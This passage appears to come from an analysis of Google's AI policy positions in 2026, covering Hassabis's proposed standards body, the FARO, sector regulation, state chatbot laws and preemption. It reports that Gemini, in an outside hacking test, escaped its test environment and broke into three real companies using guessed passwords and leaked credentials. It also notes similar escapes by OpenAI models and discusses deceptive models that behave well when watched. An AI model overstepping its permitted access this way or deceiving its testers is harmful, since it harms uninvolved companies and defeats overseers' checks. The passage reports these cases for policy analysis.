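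Amodei also promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to Anthropic's systems so they could assess models' alignment during training. This would deal with much of Tyre's objection, because the evaluators wouldn't have to wait for a release. Hassabis's post did not commit Google DeepMind to the same step. He had handed over daily control of the laboratory five weeks earlier. Sundar Pichai wrote at the time that the change would let Hassabis devote himself to shaping the future of AGI, according to The Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum*.

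Former British prime minister Rishi Sunak, who advises Anthropic, went further than Hassabis had in July. He wrote that voluntary testing before release "was right for 2023" but "isn't enough now".

Hassabis returned to the subject at a summit in Dublin on 14 October, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems in a series of incidents. He called these "early warning shots" that could become major incidents over the next couple of years. He wanted the industry to learn about containment from biology and nuclear power and to bring in experts from those fields (The Irish Times, *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit*, 2026). Containment would address misalignment more directly than a test before release, because it limits what a system can do while its developer is still working on it.

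Hassabis said the world would eventually need some sort of international standards body, with a certification process that was "proportionate with the risks" and could change quickly, according to The Indian Express (2026). He warned against stifling innovation and thought ordinary regulation would struggle to keep up. At the same event, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said more bluntly that new safety laws were urgently needed and that some in the industry should get over their "allergy" to regulation.

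### Did Google adopt the plan?

Google had proposed a similar institution, the frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), a month before Hassabis published his essay. The FARO would impose legal duties from the start, but at first these would mostly require companies to follow their own safety frameworks. Hassabis's body would test the models itself. Testing would be voluntary at first, but the body could later keep a model off the market.

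Only Hassabis's version includes the elements that matter most for misalignment, the tests for deception and the slowdown.

It is unclear whether the company supports those additions. Hassabis published the essay on his own Substack page and signed it as head of Google DeepMind and of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Axios called it a "personal manifesto". His later phrase "our proposal" could refer to his laboratory, to Google or to the people who helped him. Pichai's message in August gave Hassabis the company's endorsement as an advocate, but it did not ask Congress to adopt his plan.

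Public evidence shows that Google wants a FINRA-style body and that Hassabis wants a stronger one, but it doesn't show whether Google's lobbyists have asked anyone for the stronger version. Lobbying disclosures can't settle this, because Google's July report covers the second quarter of 2026, which ended two weeks before the essay came out, and later reports won't show which side Google takes on a bill.

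The White House accord that Pichai signed on 29 September covers models during training, which Hassabis's review before release would not cover. But it lets each company choose its own auditor, whereas Hassabis wanted one body to set the tests for everyone.

### The Gemini intrusions

One of the incidents involved Google's own model. In May 2026 Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for Google and its rivals, was measuring Gemini's hacking abilities. It told the model to obtain information from a fictional company. But a real company had the same name, and the test environment, which should have been isolated, was connected to the internet.

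In the first intrusion, Gemini guessed a password to enter the real company's service. In two other runs, it searched the web for the company's name, found login details for other businesses in public repositories and used them to enter those businesses' systems (Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*). Google said that the model stopped each time it identified the system as real, and did no damage.

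Irregular told Google about the intrusions in late July, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Google informed the three businesses and the federal authorities but not the public. It confirmed the intrusions only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them in the autumn, by which time OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for security weaknesses and report them to the owner. The comparison is weak because companies that offer bug bounties have invited researchers to test their systems.

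Google also said that it did not regard the incidents as misalignment, because the model stopped once it understood what it was doing. Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, this is a reasonable description of the first intrusion. The harm came from facts about the outside world, a shared name and a faulty test environment, so it was a mistake. The other two are harder to classify. Gemini used login details belonging to companies it had not been told to attack, so the classification depends on what the model had registered about the owners before it logged in. Google's accounts to journalists don't show this. None of the three incidents came close to causing severe harm.

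The standards body Hassabis proposes might not have changed much. The intrusions took place during testing, while he asks labs to cooperate on critical weaknesses found after release and proposes no duty to report incidents during tests. Outside testing can also create danger when the testers' own systems leak, which is a good reason to take his remarks about containment seriously.

Google changed its position in 2026 before Irregular reported the intrusions, so the intrusions cannot explain the change. Google published its FARO paper in June, and Hassabis published his essay in mid-July. Google did know about the intrusions when Pichai signed the September accord, which includes a promise to prevent unintended hacking.

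In Google's public response, Heather Adkins, its vice-president of security engineering, said that the company had worked with Irregular on changes to the tests, and that the events showed the importance of "training powerful AI models to act responsibly" (BOL News' *Google Gemini hacks three companies during security test*). Neither point is a request to a government. It is unclear whether Google has since changed its policy requests. An obvious one would be a legal duty to report such incidents, which would have applied to Google in this case.

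## Mistakes: the case for regulation by sector

Gemini's first intrusion in Irregular's test counts as a mistake under Shah and colleagues' definition. They left mistakes out of their strategy because they considered them manageable. Google's policy staff have had a plan suited to handling mistakes since 2023. They want the regulators that already oversee hospitals, banks and transport to oversee AI in those fields too.

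### How hub-and-spoke regulation works

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, asked how to make AI systems accountable. In reply, Google proposed a "hub-and-spoke" design, which Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'* quotes at length. The hub is a central agency with technical expertise, such as NIST, which would advise other regulators. The spokes are the regulators of particular fields, such as finance and health care. They would use their existing powers to regulate AI in their fields and, where necessary, explain how current rules apply to it.

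Google thought sector regulators would do better than a new agency writing "upstream rules" that could not adapt to so many different uses of AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed a new agency that would license AI, according to Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023).

Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that monitors emergency patients and warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program relies on a racing heart as a sign of sepsis, so it misses patients on beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart. Before the sale, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, could have asked for evidence that the program worked on different kinds of patients. NIST could have supplied a method for testing this. Once nurses noticed the missed cases, the FDA could collect reports from other hospitals,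 warn doctors and press the company to fix or withdraw the program.

Under the rule in Google's March 2025 submission that responsibility depends on control, the software company would be at fault if it had hidden a gap in its test data, and the hospital would be at fault if it had switched off the alarms. If the program ran on a Gemini model, Google would have to give the software company enough documentation to comply with the law, but Google would probably bear little of the blame.

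The design suits mistakes because the researchers define them as having causes in the outside world, and sector regulators know their own part of that world. FDA staff already understand beta blockers, for example, while a general AI agency would have to learn about them as well as mortgages and railway signals. The harm also depends on the use. Leaving out one detail in fifty is a nuisance in a meeting summary but dangerous in a list of a patient's allergies, so a single error limit would be too strict for the first or too lax for the second. Sector regulators already have ways to catch errors, such as inspections and recalls. In its comments to the same agency, the consumer group Public Knowledge (2023) also wanted to rely on these regulators, but as part of a "hybrid approach".

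Regulation by sector works less well when a product belongs to no particular sector. Suppose a doctor asks an ordinary chatbot for a drug dose and gets the wrong one. According to the AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter*, the FDA's authority over a drug begins when a company markets it. The equivalent moment for AI is hard to identify. If the chatbot's developer never sold it as a medical product, the FDA might have had nothing to review. Legislators can fill such gaps one at a time. Colorado passed two bills on AI in health care in 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*.

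Even when a regulator has authority, it may struggle to find out who made the mistake. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, points out that most laws are designed around a specific act, an injured person and a responsible institution, while an AI harm may involve several companies, data sources and human decisions. Google's rule about control helps only if someone can work out who controlled what.

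### How Google's position changed

Google repeated the idea for the next two years. Kent Walker, who oversees its policy work, said that the country needed "every agency to be an AI agency" more than it needed a new agency, according to The Hill's *Google global affairs chief says global alignment on AI 'going surprisingly well'* (2023). In *7 principles for getting AI regulation right* (2024), Walker compared AI with engines and electricity, which have no department or single law of their own. He asked lawmakers to fill gaps in existing laws and to focus on AI systems' outputs, so that regulators would not have to manage fast-changing computer science.

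The "sector-specific" passage in Google's 2025 submission kept this design but emphasized technical standards more. Google argued that standards were often better than thresholds written into law because standards keep up with the technology more easily. In March 2026, the White House similarly urged Congress to rely on existing laws and limit new agencies, according to Baker McKenzie's *Adam Aft on AI Policy* (2026).

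Three months later Google still wanted existing laws, amended where necessary, for "widely-deployed" AI, but for frontier models it proposed the FARO, the industry-funded regulator described earlier. The FARO would apply rules to a model before anybody had put it to use, although Google had objected to such upstream rules in 2023. It is less clear how strict the rules would be. Google's paper compares the FARO with bodies that enforce binding rules on their members, but Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, described the audits as "voluntary".

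### Risks that belong to no sector

Google had good reason to make an exception for frontier models, because some dangers arise before a model is used. For example, a spy could copy the weights of an unreleased model, when there is not yet a patient or borrower to protect or a product for a sector regulator to inspect. The police could pursue the thief, but under a pure hub-and-spoke system no regulator would have had the job of checking the developer's security beforehand.

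A model that deceives its testers is an even harder case. A developer might use it internally for months to write code. A regulator who looked only at its outputs would see good work, because a deceptive model behaves well when people are watching.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, made the same objection in its reply to Walker, *Statement on Google's AI Principles* (2024). It gave the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold's outputs are harmless, but similar methods could be used to design poisons. The group argued that for the worst risks, regulators sometimes have to "look under the hood" before anything has gone wrong.

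Regulation by sector is also poorly suited to the two settings where Shah and colleagues thought severe mistakes most plausible. A scientist whose AI system invents a dangerous organism may never have sold anything. Armies largely supervise themselves, which makes Google's 2025 request to keep the risk guidelines for national-security AI more useful than it looks.

Google's best reply is that a good hub can deal with risks that no spoke covers. NIST could publish standards for protecting weights and tests for dangerous abilities, and revise them as models changed. Congress can't rewrite a law every few months, and a test fixed in law could soon become useless. Even critics of the FARO accept part of this argument. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Duffy and Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at NIST, write that there is no settled science for assessing frontier models.

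But a standard does little good if careless companies can ignore it. The Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* noted during the 2023 debate that NIST lacks the authority to enforce rules. The Center for AI Policy supported a hub-and-spoke system only if the hub had "real regulatory authority", which ruled out NIST. It also argued that if one AI system can act as a therapist, a pharmacist and a taxi driver, it makes little sense to divide its regulation among 20 agencies, none of which would understand it well. A dedicated regulator could employ enough specialists to understand it.

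There were other options in 2023. Consumer Reports wanted the Federal Trade Commission, an existing agency with broad powers over business, to take charge. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed any system that treated new AI tools as "guilty until proven innocent", according to Reason, which warned that licences would delay useful products. Such delays are a strong objection to licensing a medical program that would save lives, but a weaker one to checking how a handful of companies guard their most dangerous models.

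The FARO would partly solve the problem of theft. Google wants each developer's safety framework to include measures to protect unreleased weights, and auditors could check whether the developer had followed them. However, the FARO might give spies a new target. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading model would be extremely attractive to them.

The FARO would do less about a model that deceives its testers, because Google wants to define frontier models only by their cyber and weapons abilities. In a July 2026 interview on the legal podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026), the host asked whether an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models called for something as drastic as a kill switch. Walker replied that the FARO would complement government testing for the same cyber and weapons risks. He later called regulating "outputs, not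 inputs" a guiding principle for the FARO too. That rule makes sense for a sepsis alarm, but it would leave regulators poorly placed to catch a deceptive model.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest a better solution. They would accept a body inspired by FINRA, but they want companies to commit to several years of funding and of access to their models, including systems used only internally. Evaluators would then at least have a chance to study a deceptive model before its release. Adding this to Google's proposal would answer most of the objection about risks that arise before use.

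### The state chatbot laws

Laws on chatbots for children are a practical test of Google's principle because they address a specific use and specific harms. Several families have sued AI companies after teenagers who had confided in chatbots died by suicide. In the safety researchers' terms, a chatbot that flirts with a 13-year-old because it lacks information about her age has made a mistake. If it was trained to keep users attached whatever the consequences, the case is closer to misalignment.

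In September 2026, NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* reported that the technology industry had contributed heavily to many state chatbot bills. People NPR interviewed said bills in at least ten states shared similar language. In Colorado, a source said Google had worked on the state's bill with a nonprofit, Healthier Colorado. A Republican legislator said a Google lobbyist had been "shopping" the bill and had asked them to sponsor it.

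Both sources were anonymous, so the evidence that Google helped write the Colorado bill is weaker than the evidence that it backed similar ones. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, published in March, found that Google had openly supported bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and that a Google representative had proposed changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii.

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado bill on 29 May, and its main duties begin on 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), companies that offer chatbots must:

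- estimate users' ages;
- tell users that they are talking to an AI system;
- follow a protocol when someone mentions suicide or self-harm, and report on it to the attorney general every year;
- stop offering children points or rewards that encourage them to keep chatting;
- take "technically feasible measures" to prevent sexual content and simulated emotional dependence when the user is a child.

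These duties are real and resemble the rules for children that Google asked Congress to pass a month later. The House version raised the penalty for each violation to $5,000, from $1,000 in the original bill, and counted each unlawful output as a separate violation (Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026)).

The dispute is mostly about which products the law leaves out. The final law excludes 12 categories by NPR's count, including tools for developers, customer-service bots, products marketed for business productivity and chatbots within search engines. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told NPR that companies could claim ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot are tools for developers or researchers, and that Google's Gemini could benefit from the exemption for search engines.

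The first claim seems doubtful, because the House version exempted only products "primarily designed and marketed" for developers or researchers, and millions of ordinary people use ChatGPT. The search exemption is a bigger gap, because a child can have much the same conversation with a chatbot inside a search engine as with a separate app. Google would have a strong case that this exemption covers its search chatbot, and a weaker case that it covers the separate Gemini app.

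Some of the exemptions follow Google's principle of regulating outputs. Under the House version, a voice assistant was exempt only if it could not produce sexual content or keep up a conversation about suicide. But a shopping assistant was exempt because of its purpose, whatever it might say to a child. The exemption for search engines is hard to defend on Google's principle, since the harm to a child doesn't depend on where the company puts the chatbot. The rules for children in Google's June paper include no list of exempt products.

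Critics also object to the words "technically feasible". Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer for families suing AI companies, told NPR that companies would decide for themselves what was feasible. The original bill required "reasonable" measures. Depending on how courts and the attorney general read it, the new wording could be stricter, because a measure can be feasible and still cost more than a company considers reasonable. Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter died by suicide after using Character.AI chatbots, thought the standard too deferential and asked the governor to veto the bill, according to *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids* (Murray, 2026).

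The bills in other states raise similar problems. Transformer compared six and found that every one except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service. Only the attorney general could enforce the strictest bill, so families could not sue under it. NPR also found bills that protected a chatbot's developer when another company deployed it, which matches Google's 2025 position on liability.

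Google did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions or its part in the bills. Sean Camacho, a Democrat who sponsored the Colorado bill, defended it to NPR, saying it had to allow commercial uses such as insurance, theme parks and search engines. Healthier Colorado's *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* (2026) also defends the law. The Chamber of Progress, a trade association whose members include Google, criticised the bills on different grounds from the safety campaigners. According to Transformer, it thought that Hawaii's provisions on recognising children could force companies to verify users' ages or collect too much data about them.

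In March 2026 the family of a 36-year-old Florida man who died by suicide sued Google, alleging that its chatbot, Gemini, had encouraged him to commit mass violence. Google told NPR that "unfortunately AI models are not perfect" and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline. In effect, the company was describing a mistake. A law that requires a working protocol for such conversations is the kind of narrow rule that Google has recommended since 2023, and a company that believed in such rules would want this one to cover every chatbot that can have these conversations.

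## Structural risks and the policies that would address them

Structural risks are harder to regulate than chatbots because no single company causes them. A rule for chatbots can work because one company makes each chatbot and can change it. If Shah and colleagues are right that structural risks often call for new norms or institutions, a developer can do more about them through policy work than through technical research, and Google's requests to governments matter more for these risks than for the other three areas.

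### Is this a job for the policy staff?

A government can change the incentives behind a harm, and a single developer can usually only ask it to.

Shah and colleagues describe a tool called Concordia, which lets researchers fill a simulated world with AI agents, change one of its rules and watch what happens. A laboratory could use it to test a market policy before a government adopts it. Some of the other risks they list have no obvious policy answer. They worry that AI systems will undermine people's sense of achievement by doing their work for them, and it's hard to imagine a law that would fix this. They also mention that AI systems might become conscious, a question that scientists and philosophers would need to take up before lobbyists do.

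A company may also not be the right one to write some of these policies. Hassabis wrote in his July 2026 essay that the economic and philosophical questions "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone". Andy Hall of Stanford University is harsher. In an article excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), he argues that AI companies can't hand down a new social contract, because the people affected by a change usually have to extract one from the powerful. This is a good reason for Google not to expect the last word, but a weaker reason for it to request nothing, since Congress is free to refuse, as it is when Google asks for power lines.

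Shah and colleagues take some comfort in how slowly structural harms develop, writing that "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract" the cause. This looks optimistic, given that they also find it plausible that AI systems will automate AI research and speed up their own improvement, which would leave "very little calendar time" to notice problems and react. Institutions take a long time to build. Hassabis called for international AI bodies in October 2023 and published a detailed plan for an American one in July 2026, but nobody had yet built it. If progress does accelerate, developers would have to ask for new institutions well before the harm was obvious.

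The inference therefore holds best where the harm comes from incentives that a government could change, as with races between developers, interactions among AI agents, job losses, and the spread of power.

### Races between developers

Suppose two laboratories must each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 2 points, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each laboratory does better by racing, whether its rival slows down (3 instead of 2) or races (1 instead of 0). Both therefore race and get 1 point each, although they could have had 2.

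A 2-point penalty for racing would make slowing down the better choice whatever the rival did. But someone has to be able to detect the racing and impose the penalty, and neither laboratory can do that to the other.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the real situation in the same terms, reporting a growing view among AI leaders that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". Unlike in the example, there are more than two developers, some of them abroad, and one that expected enormous rewards from winning might prefer the race even to a joint slowdown. Still, Hassabis evidently sees the problem, writing that the field was "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" and was not giving itself the time to deal with the technical risks.

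On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported the letter (The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a laboratory environment and hacked another company (6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

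The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (2026) also named Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Dragan is one of the 2025 safety paper's 30 authors. The paper set structural risks aside as too much for a developer to address, and by signing, she asked a government to address one of them. 6abc reported that vice presidents at Google signed too.

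The letter asked for the means to carry out a slowdown if one became necessary, not for a slowdown itself. In the example above, that would be the ability to detect racing. One such tool might be a way to check that a rival had stopped a training run without exposing the rival's trade secrets. On the three tests for a policy request, the letter names the race, could reduce it only if governments later used the tools, and would place no duty on developers.

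Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that the letter had 1,224 signatures a day after its publication and that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it as companies. Google does not appear to have endorsed it, though there is no sign that it opposed it either. Its silence is only weak evidence of what it wanted, because a large listed company may be slow to sign anything. Google's formal requests don't make its position clear either. In March 2025 it asked the government to secure America's lead in AI, citing competition with China as one reason, and the regulator it proposed in June 2026 would have no power over the pace of development.

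The best counter-evidence is Hassabis's proposal for a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. A slowdown is aimed directly at a structural risk, and Hassabis is the most prominent person in Google's AI work. However, he gave the slowdown only part of one sentence, and his proposal may not represent the company's view. In September the DeepMind Institute, a new forum run by Google and Google DeepMind, republished his essay on its website, which carries a notice that such pieces "should not be read as Google's official view". Nobody at Google appears to have proposed a limit that an inspector could check, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model.

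### AI agents that affect one another

Suppose a thousand importers let AI agents book their shipping. A rumour spreads that dockers at one port will strike, and within seconds several hundred agents move their cargo to the next port along the coast. The price there triples, which other agents take as evidence for the rumour, so they move their cargo too. By lunchtime the first port is nearly empty, though there is no strike, and the second is turning ships away. Every agent did what its owner wanted, so aligning any one of them better would not have helped.

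A government could respond by requiring each agent to carry an identifier linked to its owner and to limit how many bookings it changes in a minute. It could also require all agents to stop when orders jump abnormally, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a sharp fall.

It would also have to decide who pays for the damage. Google's rule that responsibility follows control gives no clear answer, because each importer controlled only its own bookings and nobody controlled the rush. A legislature could make the booking platform liable, since it was best placed to install a brake, or make all the importers pay into a common fund. But platform liability might lead cautious platforms to shut out small importers' agents, and a common fund would charge careful owners for the behaviour of careless ones.

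Google does not appear to have asked for either kind of rule.

Google DeepMind's researchers have at least analysed the problem. Shah and colleagues mention "multi-multi alignment", the problem of making many AI systems work well for many people at once, and would class most harms from its failure as structural. *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, October 2026) studies agents that work together inside companies. It separates competence, or skill at tasks such as coding, from coordination, the ability of agents to cooperate. Alex Imas, Google DeepMind's director of AGI economics, writes in his summary of the essay that the visible transformation of the economy may come from better coordination, which most benchmarks don't yet track.

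Imas and colleagues focus more on how firms and wages will change than on accidents like the one at the ports. But agents that can run a company together could also fail together, or cooperate in ways their owners didn't intend. Governments already test single models, so an easy request would be for the standards body to also test how groups of agents behave. Hassabis's essay doesn't mention groups.

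### Jobs, wages and concentrated power

Shah and colleagues list growing inequality among the problems that could make a democracy harder to run. They also argue that companies will keep investing in AI because wages make up more than half of the world's output, so the incentive to automate labour is "extraordinarily large". Most people live on the wages that attract this investment.

In March 2025 Google asked the government for wider access to AI training, citing changes in the future of work. This is the best evidence that it had a structural risk in mind at the time. But Google also needs electricians for its data centres and customers who know how to use its products, so it had good reason to ask for training even if it expected no unemployment. Training could help a bookkeeper whose job disappears to become an electrician. It would help much less in the severe case, where AI took over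 many kinds of work at once, because there would be fewer jobs to train for.

By June 2026 Google had gone a little further, with its conditional support for stronger unemployment insurance if data showed job losses.

Its economists have gone much further. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) compared eleven policies by their effects on people's welfare and power as citizens, whether they would work in different economic futures, and how feasible they were. They would match the response to data on employment, wages and workers' share of income. For a mild disruption they suggest familiar measures such as unemployment insurance, tax credits for low earners and retraining by employers. For deeper job losses they suggest a negative income tax, and for a lasting change in the labour market, wider ownership of capital. A related paper with the same title used an automated method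 to assess 24 measures and likewise built its strategy around a negative income tax.

Under a negative income tax, the state pays people whose earnings fall below a certain level instead of taxing them. Suppose the level is $30,000 and the state pays half the shortfall. A translator whose pay drops from $30,000 to $20,000 because clients now use AI for the first draft would receive $5,000. Unemployment insurance would probably pay her nothing, since she still has a job.

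That difference could matter a great deal, because Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment. If he is right, a government that followed Google's advice and waited for job losses would act too late for the translator. The finding came out four months after Google's June paper, so Google can't be blamed for leaving it out. It also rests on an economic model, and real employers may behave differently. Still, it is a reason for Google to revise this request, and there is no sign yet that Google has done so.

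Imas and colleagues also raise the possibility of much larger companies. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a company grows until organising one more task internally costs more than buying it from somebody else. Human organisations reach that point because managers lose track of what everyone is doing. Imas writes that AI agents could let companies grow past this limit once the agents' abilities reach a certain threshold. A single company might then do work that now takes thousands of competing ones.

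Wider ownership of capital would spread the profits of such a company, but not necessarily control over it. A citizen with a few shares would receive dividends but have almost no say in how the company used its agents. Nobody at Google appears to have proposed a limit on how large an AI company may become, or on how many public functions a government may hand over to one company's systems. This is unsurprising, since Google would be an obvious target for both limits.

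Google's rivals have been more willing to make economic proposals in their own names. According to Hall, OpenAI and Anthropic have published ambitious policy memos with ideas such as shorter working weeks, public wealth funds and a new tax system. Google's nearest equivalents are in its economists' work.

### The DeepMind Institute

Google and Google DeepMind launched the institute on 16 September 2026. It gives their researchers and outsiders a place to discuss the big questions about AGI, and it aims to make academic research accessible to the public, according to *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026). Its directors are Hassabis, senior Google executive James Manyika, and Shane Legg, who is also managing editor.

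Structural risks are a large part of the DeepMind Institute's agenda. Kommersant's *Google DeepMind запустила институт для исследования общего ИИ* reported that its subjects include the regulation of communities of AI agents and the adaptation of law and public institutions to AGI. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, also mentioned the aim of giving everyone a stake in growth from AI.

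It opened with an introduction by the directors and four essays. Two were Hassabis's plan for a standards body and the essay on economic policy by Jacobs and Imas. Stephen Cave wrote a third, on what kind of society people should want AGI to bring about. He drew on the turmoil of the twentieth century to argue for a humble, pragmatic utopianism.

Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the 2025 safety paper, wrote the fourth essay, on keeping a model's written reasoning readable so that people can spot deception. According to Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate*, they suggested limiting how much computation a model may do in sequence without leaving a readable trace. Alternatively, developers could have to show that people can monitor a less transparent model just as well. The danger is misalignment, but the reason for a common rule is competition between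 developers, as it was in Hassabis's plan. Because Shah and Dragan addressed regulators as well as developers, their proposal is closer to a binding policy request than anything in the 2025 paper.

The notice on the institute's website describes all of these essays as conversation starters that reflect their authors' ideas. Most research forums have a similar notice, and it makes sense here because the directors expect contributors to disagree and to change their minds as evidence comes in. The essays would also be much duller if Google's lawyers had to adopt each one as company policy. But the notice makes it harder to influence lawmakers with the research. A senator who likes the negative income tax can cite two Google DeepMind economists in its favour, but she can't claim that Google supports it.

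The institute's ideas can reach the company's leadership. When Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August, he said he would keep working with Sundar Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters", according to 9to5Google (2026).

### Should research come before requests?

Google's best defence is that nobody knows enough yet to ask for the right things. Hall makes a version of this argument about jobs. He thinks it is still unclear whether AGI will cause large job losses, and that AI companies should focus on measuring its effects instead of proposing how to redistribute the gains. Jacobs and Imas also want more empirical testing of their own recommendations. If a company lobbied for a new tax system and turned out to be wrong about unemployment, it could do real damage and would have less credibility the next time.

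But Hall also gives a reason to prepare policies early. He expects a serious political backlash if unemployment rises by about two percentage points and the public blames AI. If nobody has prepared good policies by then, he writes, bad populist ones will win. Shah and colleagues similarly want developers to prepare for severe harms before the evidence is clear. They doubt that all their structural examples would count as severe, so this precaution doesn't automatically apply to every one, but it plausibly applies to a gradual loss of human control over politics and the economy.

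Google hasn't held its other requests to such a high standard of evidence. In 2025 it asked for permits and power lines based on a projection of how much electricity data centres would need a year later. It could treat uncertainty about jobs in a similar way by asking Congress to pass a negative income tax now that would begin only if wages or workers' share of income crossed a set threshold. The law would cost almost nothing if the job losses never came.

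The defence is stronger for some risks than for others. It is fairly convincing for interacting agents, because a speed limit that is sensible for shipping might be useless or harmful in another market, and there is little experience to go on. It is weaker for jobs, where Google DeepMind's economists have already compared the main options. It fails completely for the employees' letter on pacing AI development, because the signatories asked the government to support the development of tools that don't exist yet, and Google could have endorsed that request without waiting for any results.

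## Federal preemption and state laws on frontier AI

Congress has passed no law that makes an American developer test a frontier model or report a danger, so the existing legal duties come from the states. In March 2025 Google asked the White House to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*. No state had such a law in force then. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted one, and Congress has spent much of 2026 arguing about whether to replace all three.

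### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, the threshold that Google later proposed for its own frontier regulator, and its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company of Google's size must:

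- write a safety framework, publish it and follow it;
- publish a report on each new frontier model when it releases the model;
- tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days;
- refrain from punishing employees who report catastrophic dangers.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 is a closely related law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The FRONTIER Act is the main federal bill that would displace all three state laws. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote it with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican.

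SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define a catastrophic risk in nearly the same way. Both require a single incident that kills or seriously injures about 50 people or does $1 billion of damage, and the model must contribute in one of three ways. It could help somebody make a weapon or mount a cyberattack, which is misuse. It could evade the control of its developer or user, which is misalignment. Or it could act without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it, which might be misalignment or a mistake, depending on what the model "knew".

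The table sorts the main duties in SB 53 by risk area.

| Duty | Misuse | Misalignment | Mistakes | Structural risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Covers weapons, cyberattacks and stolen weights | Covers loss of control | Covers only catastrophic ones | Gives rivals the same minimum duty |
| Report on each new model | Lets outsiders check the risk assessment | Helps a little | Helps a little | – |
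| Incident reports | Cover stolen weights | Cover loss of control and deception of the developer | Cover only catastrophic ones | – |
| Protection for employees | Helps | Helps | Helps a little | Helps a little |

All four duties are binding, unlike Google's requests in March 2025. The protection for employees also covers harm that the developer itself intends, which Shah and colleagues' scheme leaves out. If executives decided to use a model to cause serious harm, an engineer who knew about it might be the only person able to warn the authorities.

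The laws are still fairly narrow. Even if the FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident had applied to the three Gemini intrusions in May 2026, Google might not have had to report them to the government, though the three businesses might have had a strong interest in such a report. Nobody stole the model's weights, Google reported no damage, and there is no sign that Gemini deceived Google to get round its controls. The only remaining ground is "loss of control", and Google could argue that it never lost control because the model stopped when it recognised a real system.

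### What preemption would remove

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject, even where a company could obey both laws. Or it can set a minimum and let states exceed it, which is called floor preemption. For example, many states require employers to pay more than the federal minimum wage.

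Suppose a federal law gave developers a week to report an incident. If it barred states from regulating incident reporting, it would replace both New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline. If it set only a minimum standard, it would replace California's deadline but leave New York's stricter one in place. Preemption can therefore tighten the rules in one state and loosen them in another. A bill's effect on safety depends on how strong the federal duty is and when it begins.

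Between the summer of 2025 and the end of 2026, the preemption proposals gradually became less restrictive for states and more demanding for developers.

| Proposal | What states would lose | What developers would take on |
|---|---|---|
| Senate moratorium, 2025 | Power to regulate AI, for ten years | Nothing |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Power to regulate AI development | Very little |
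| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Power to regulate development, for three years | Safety plans, outside audits, disclosure |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Power to add duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | The same kinds of duty, plus continuous outside assessment and emergency orders |
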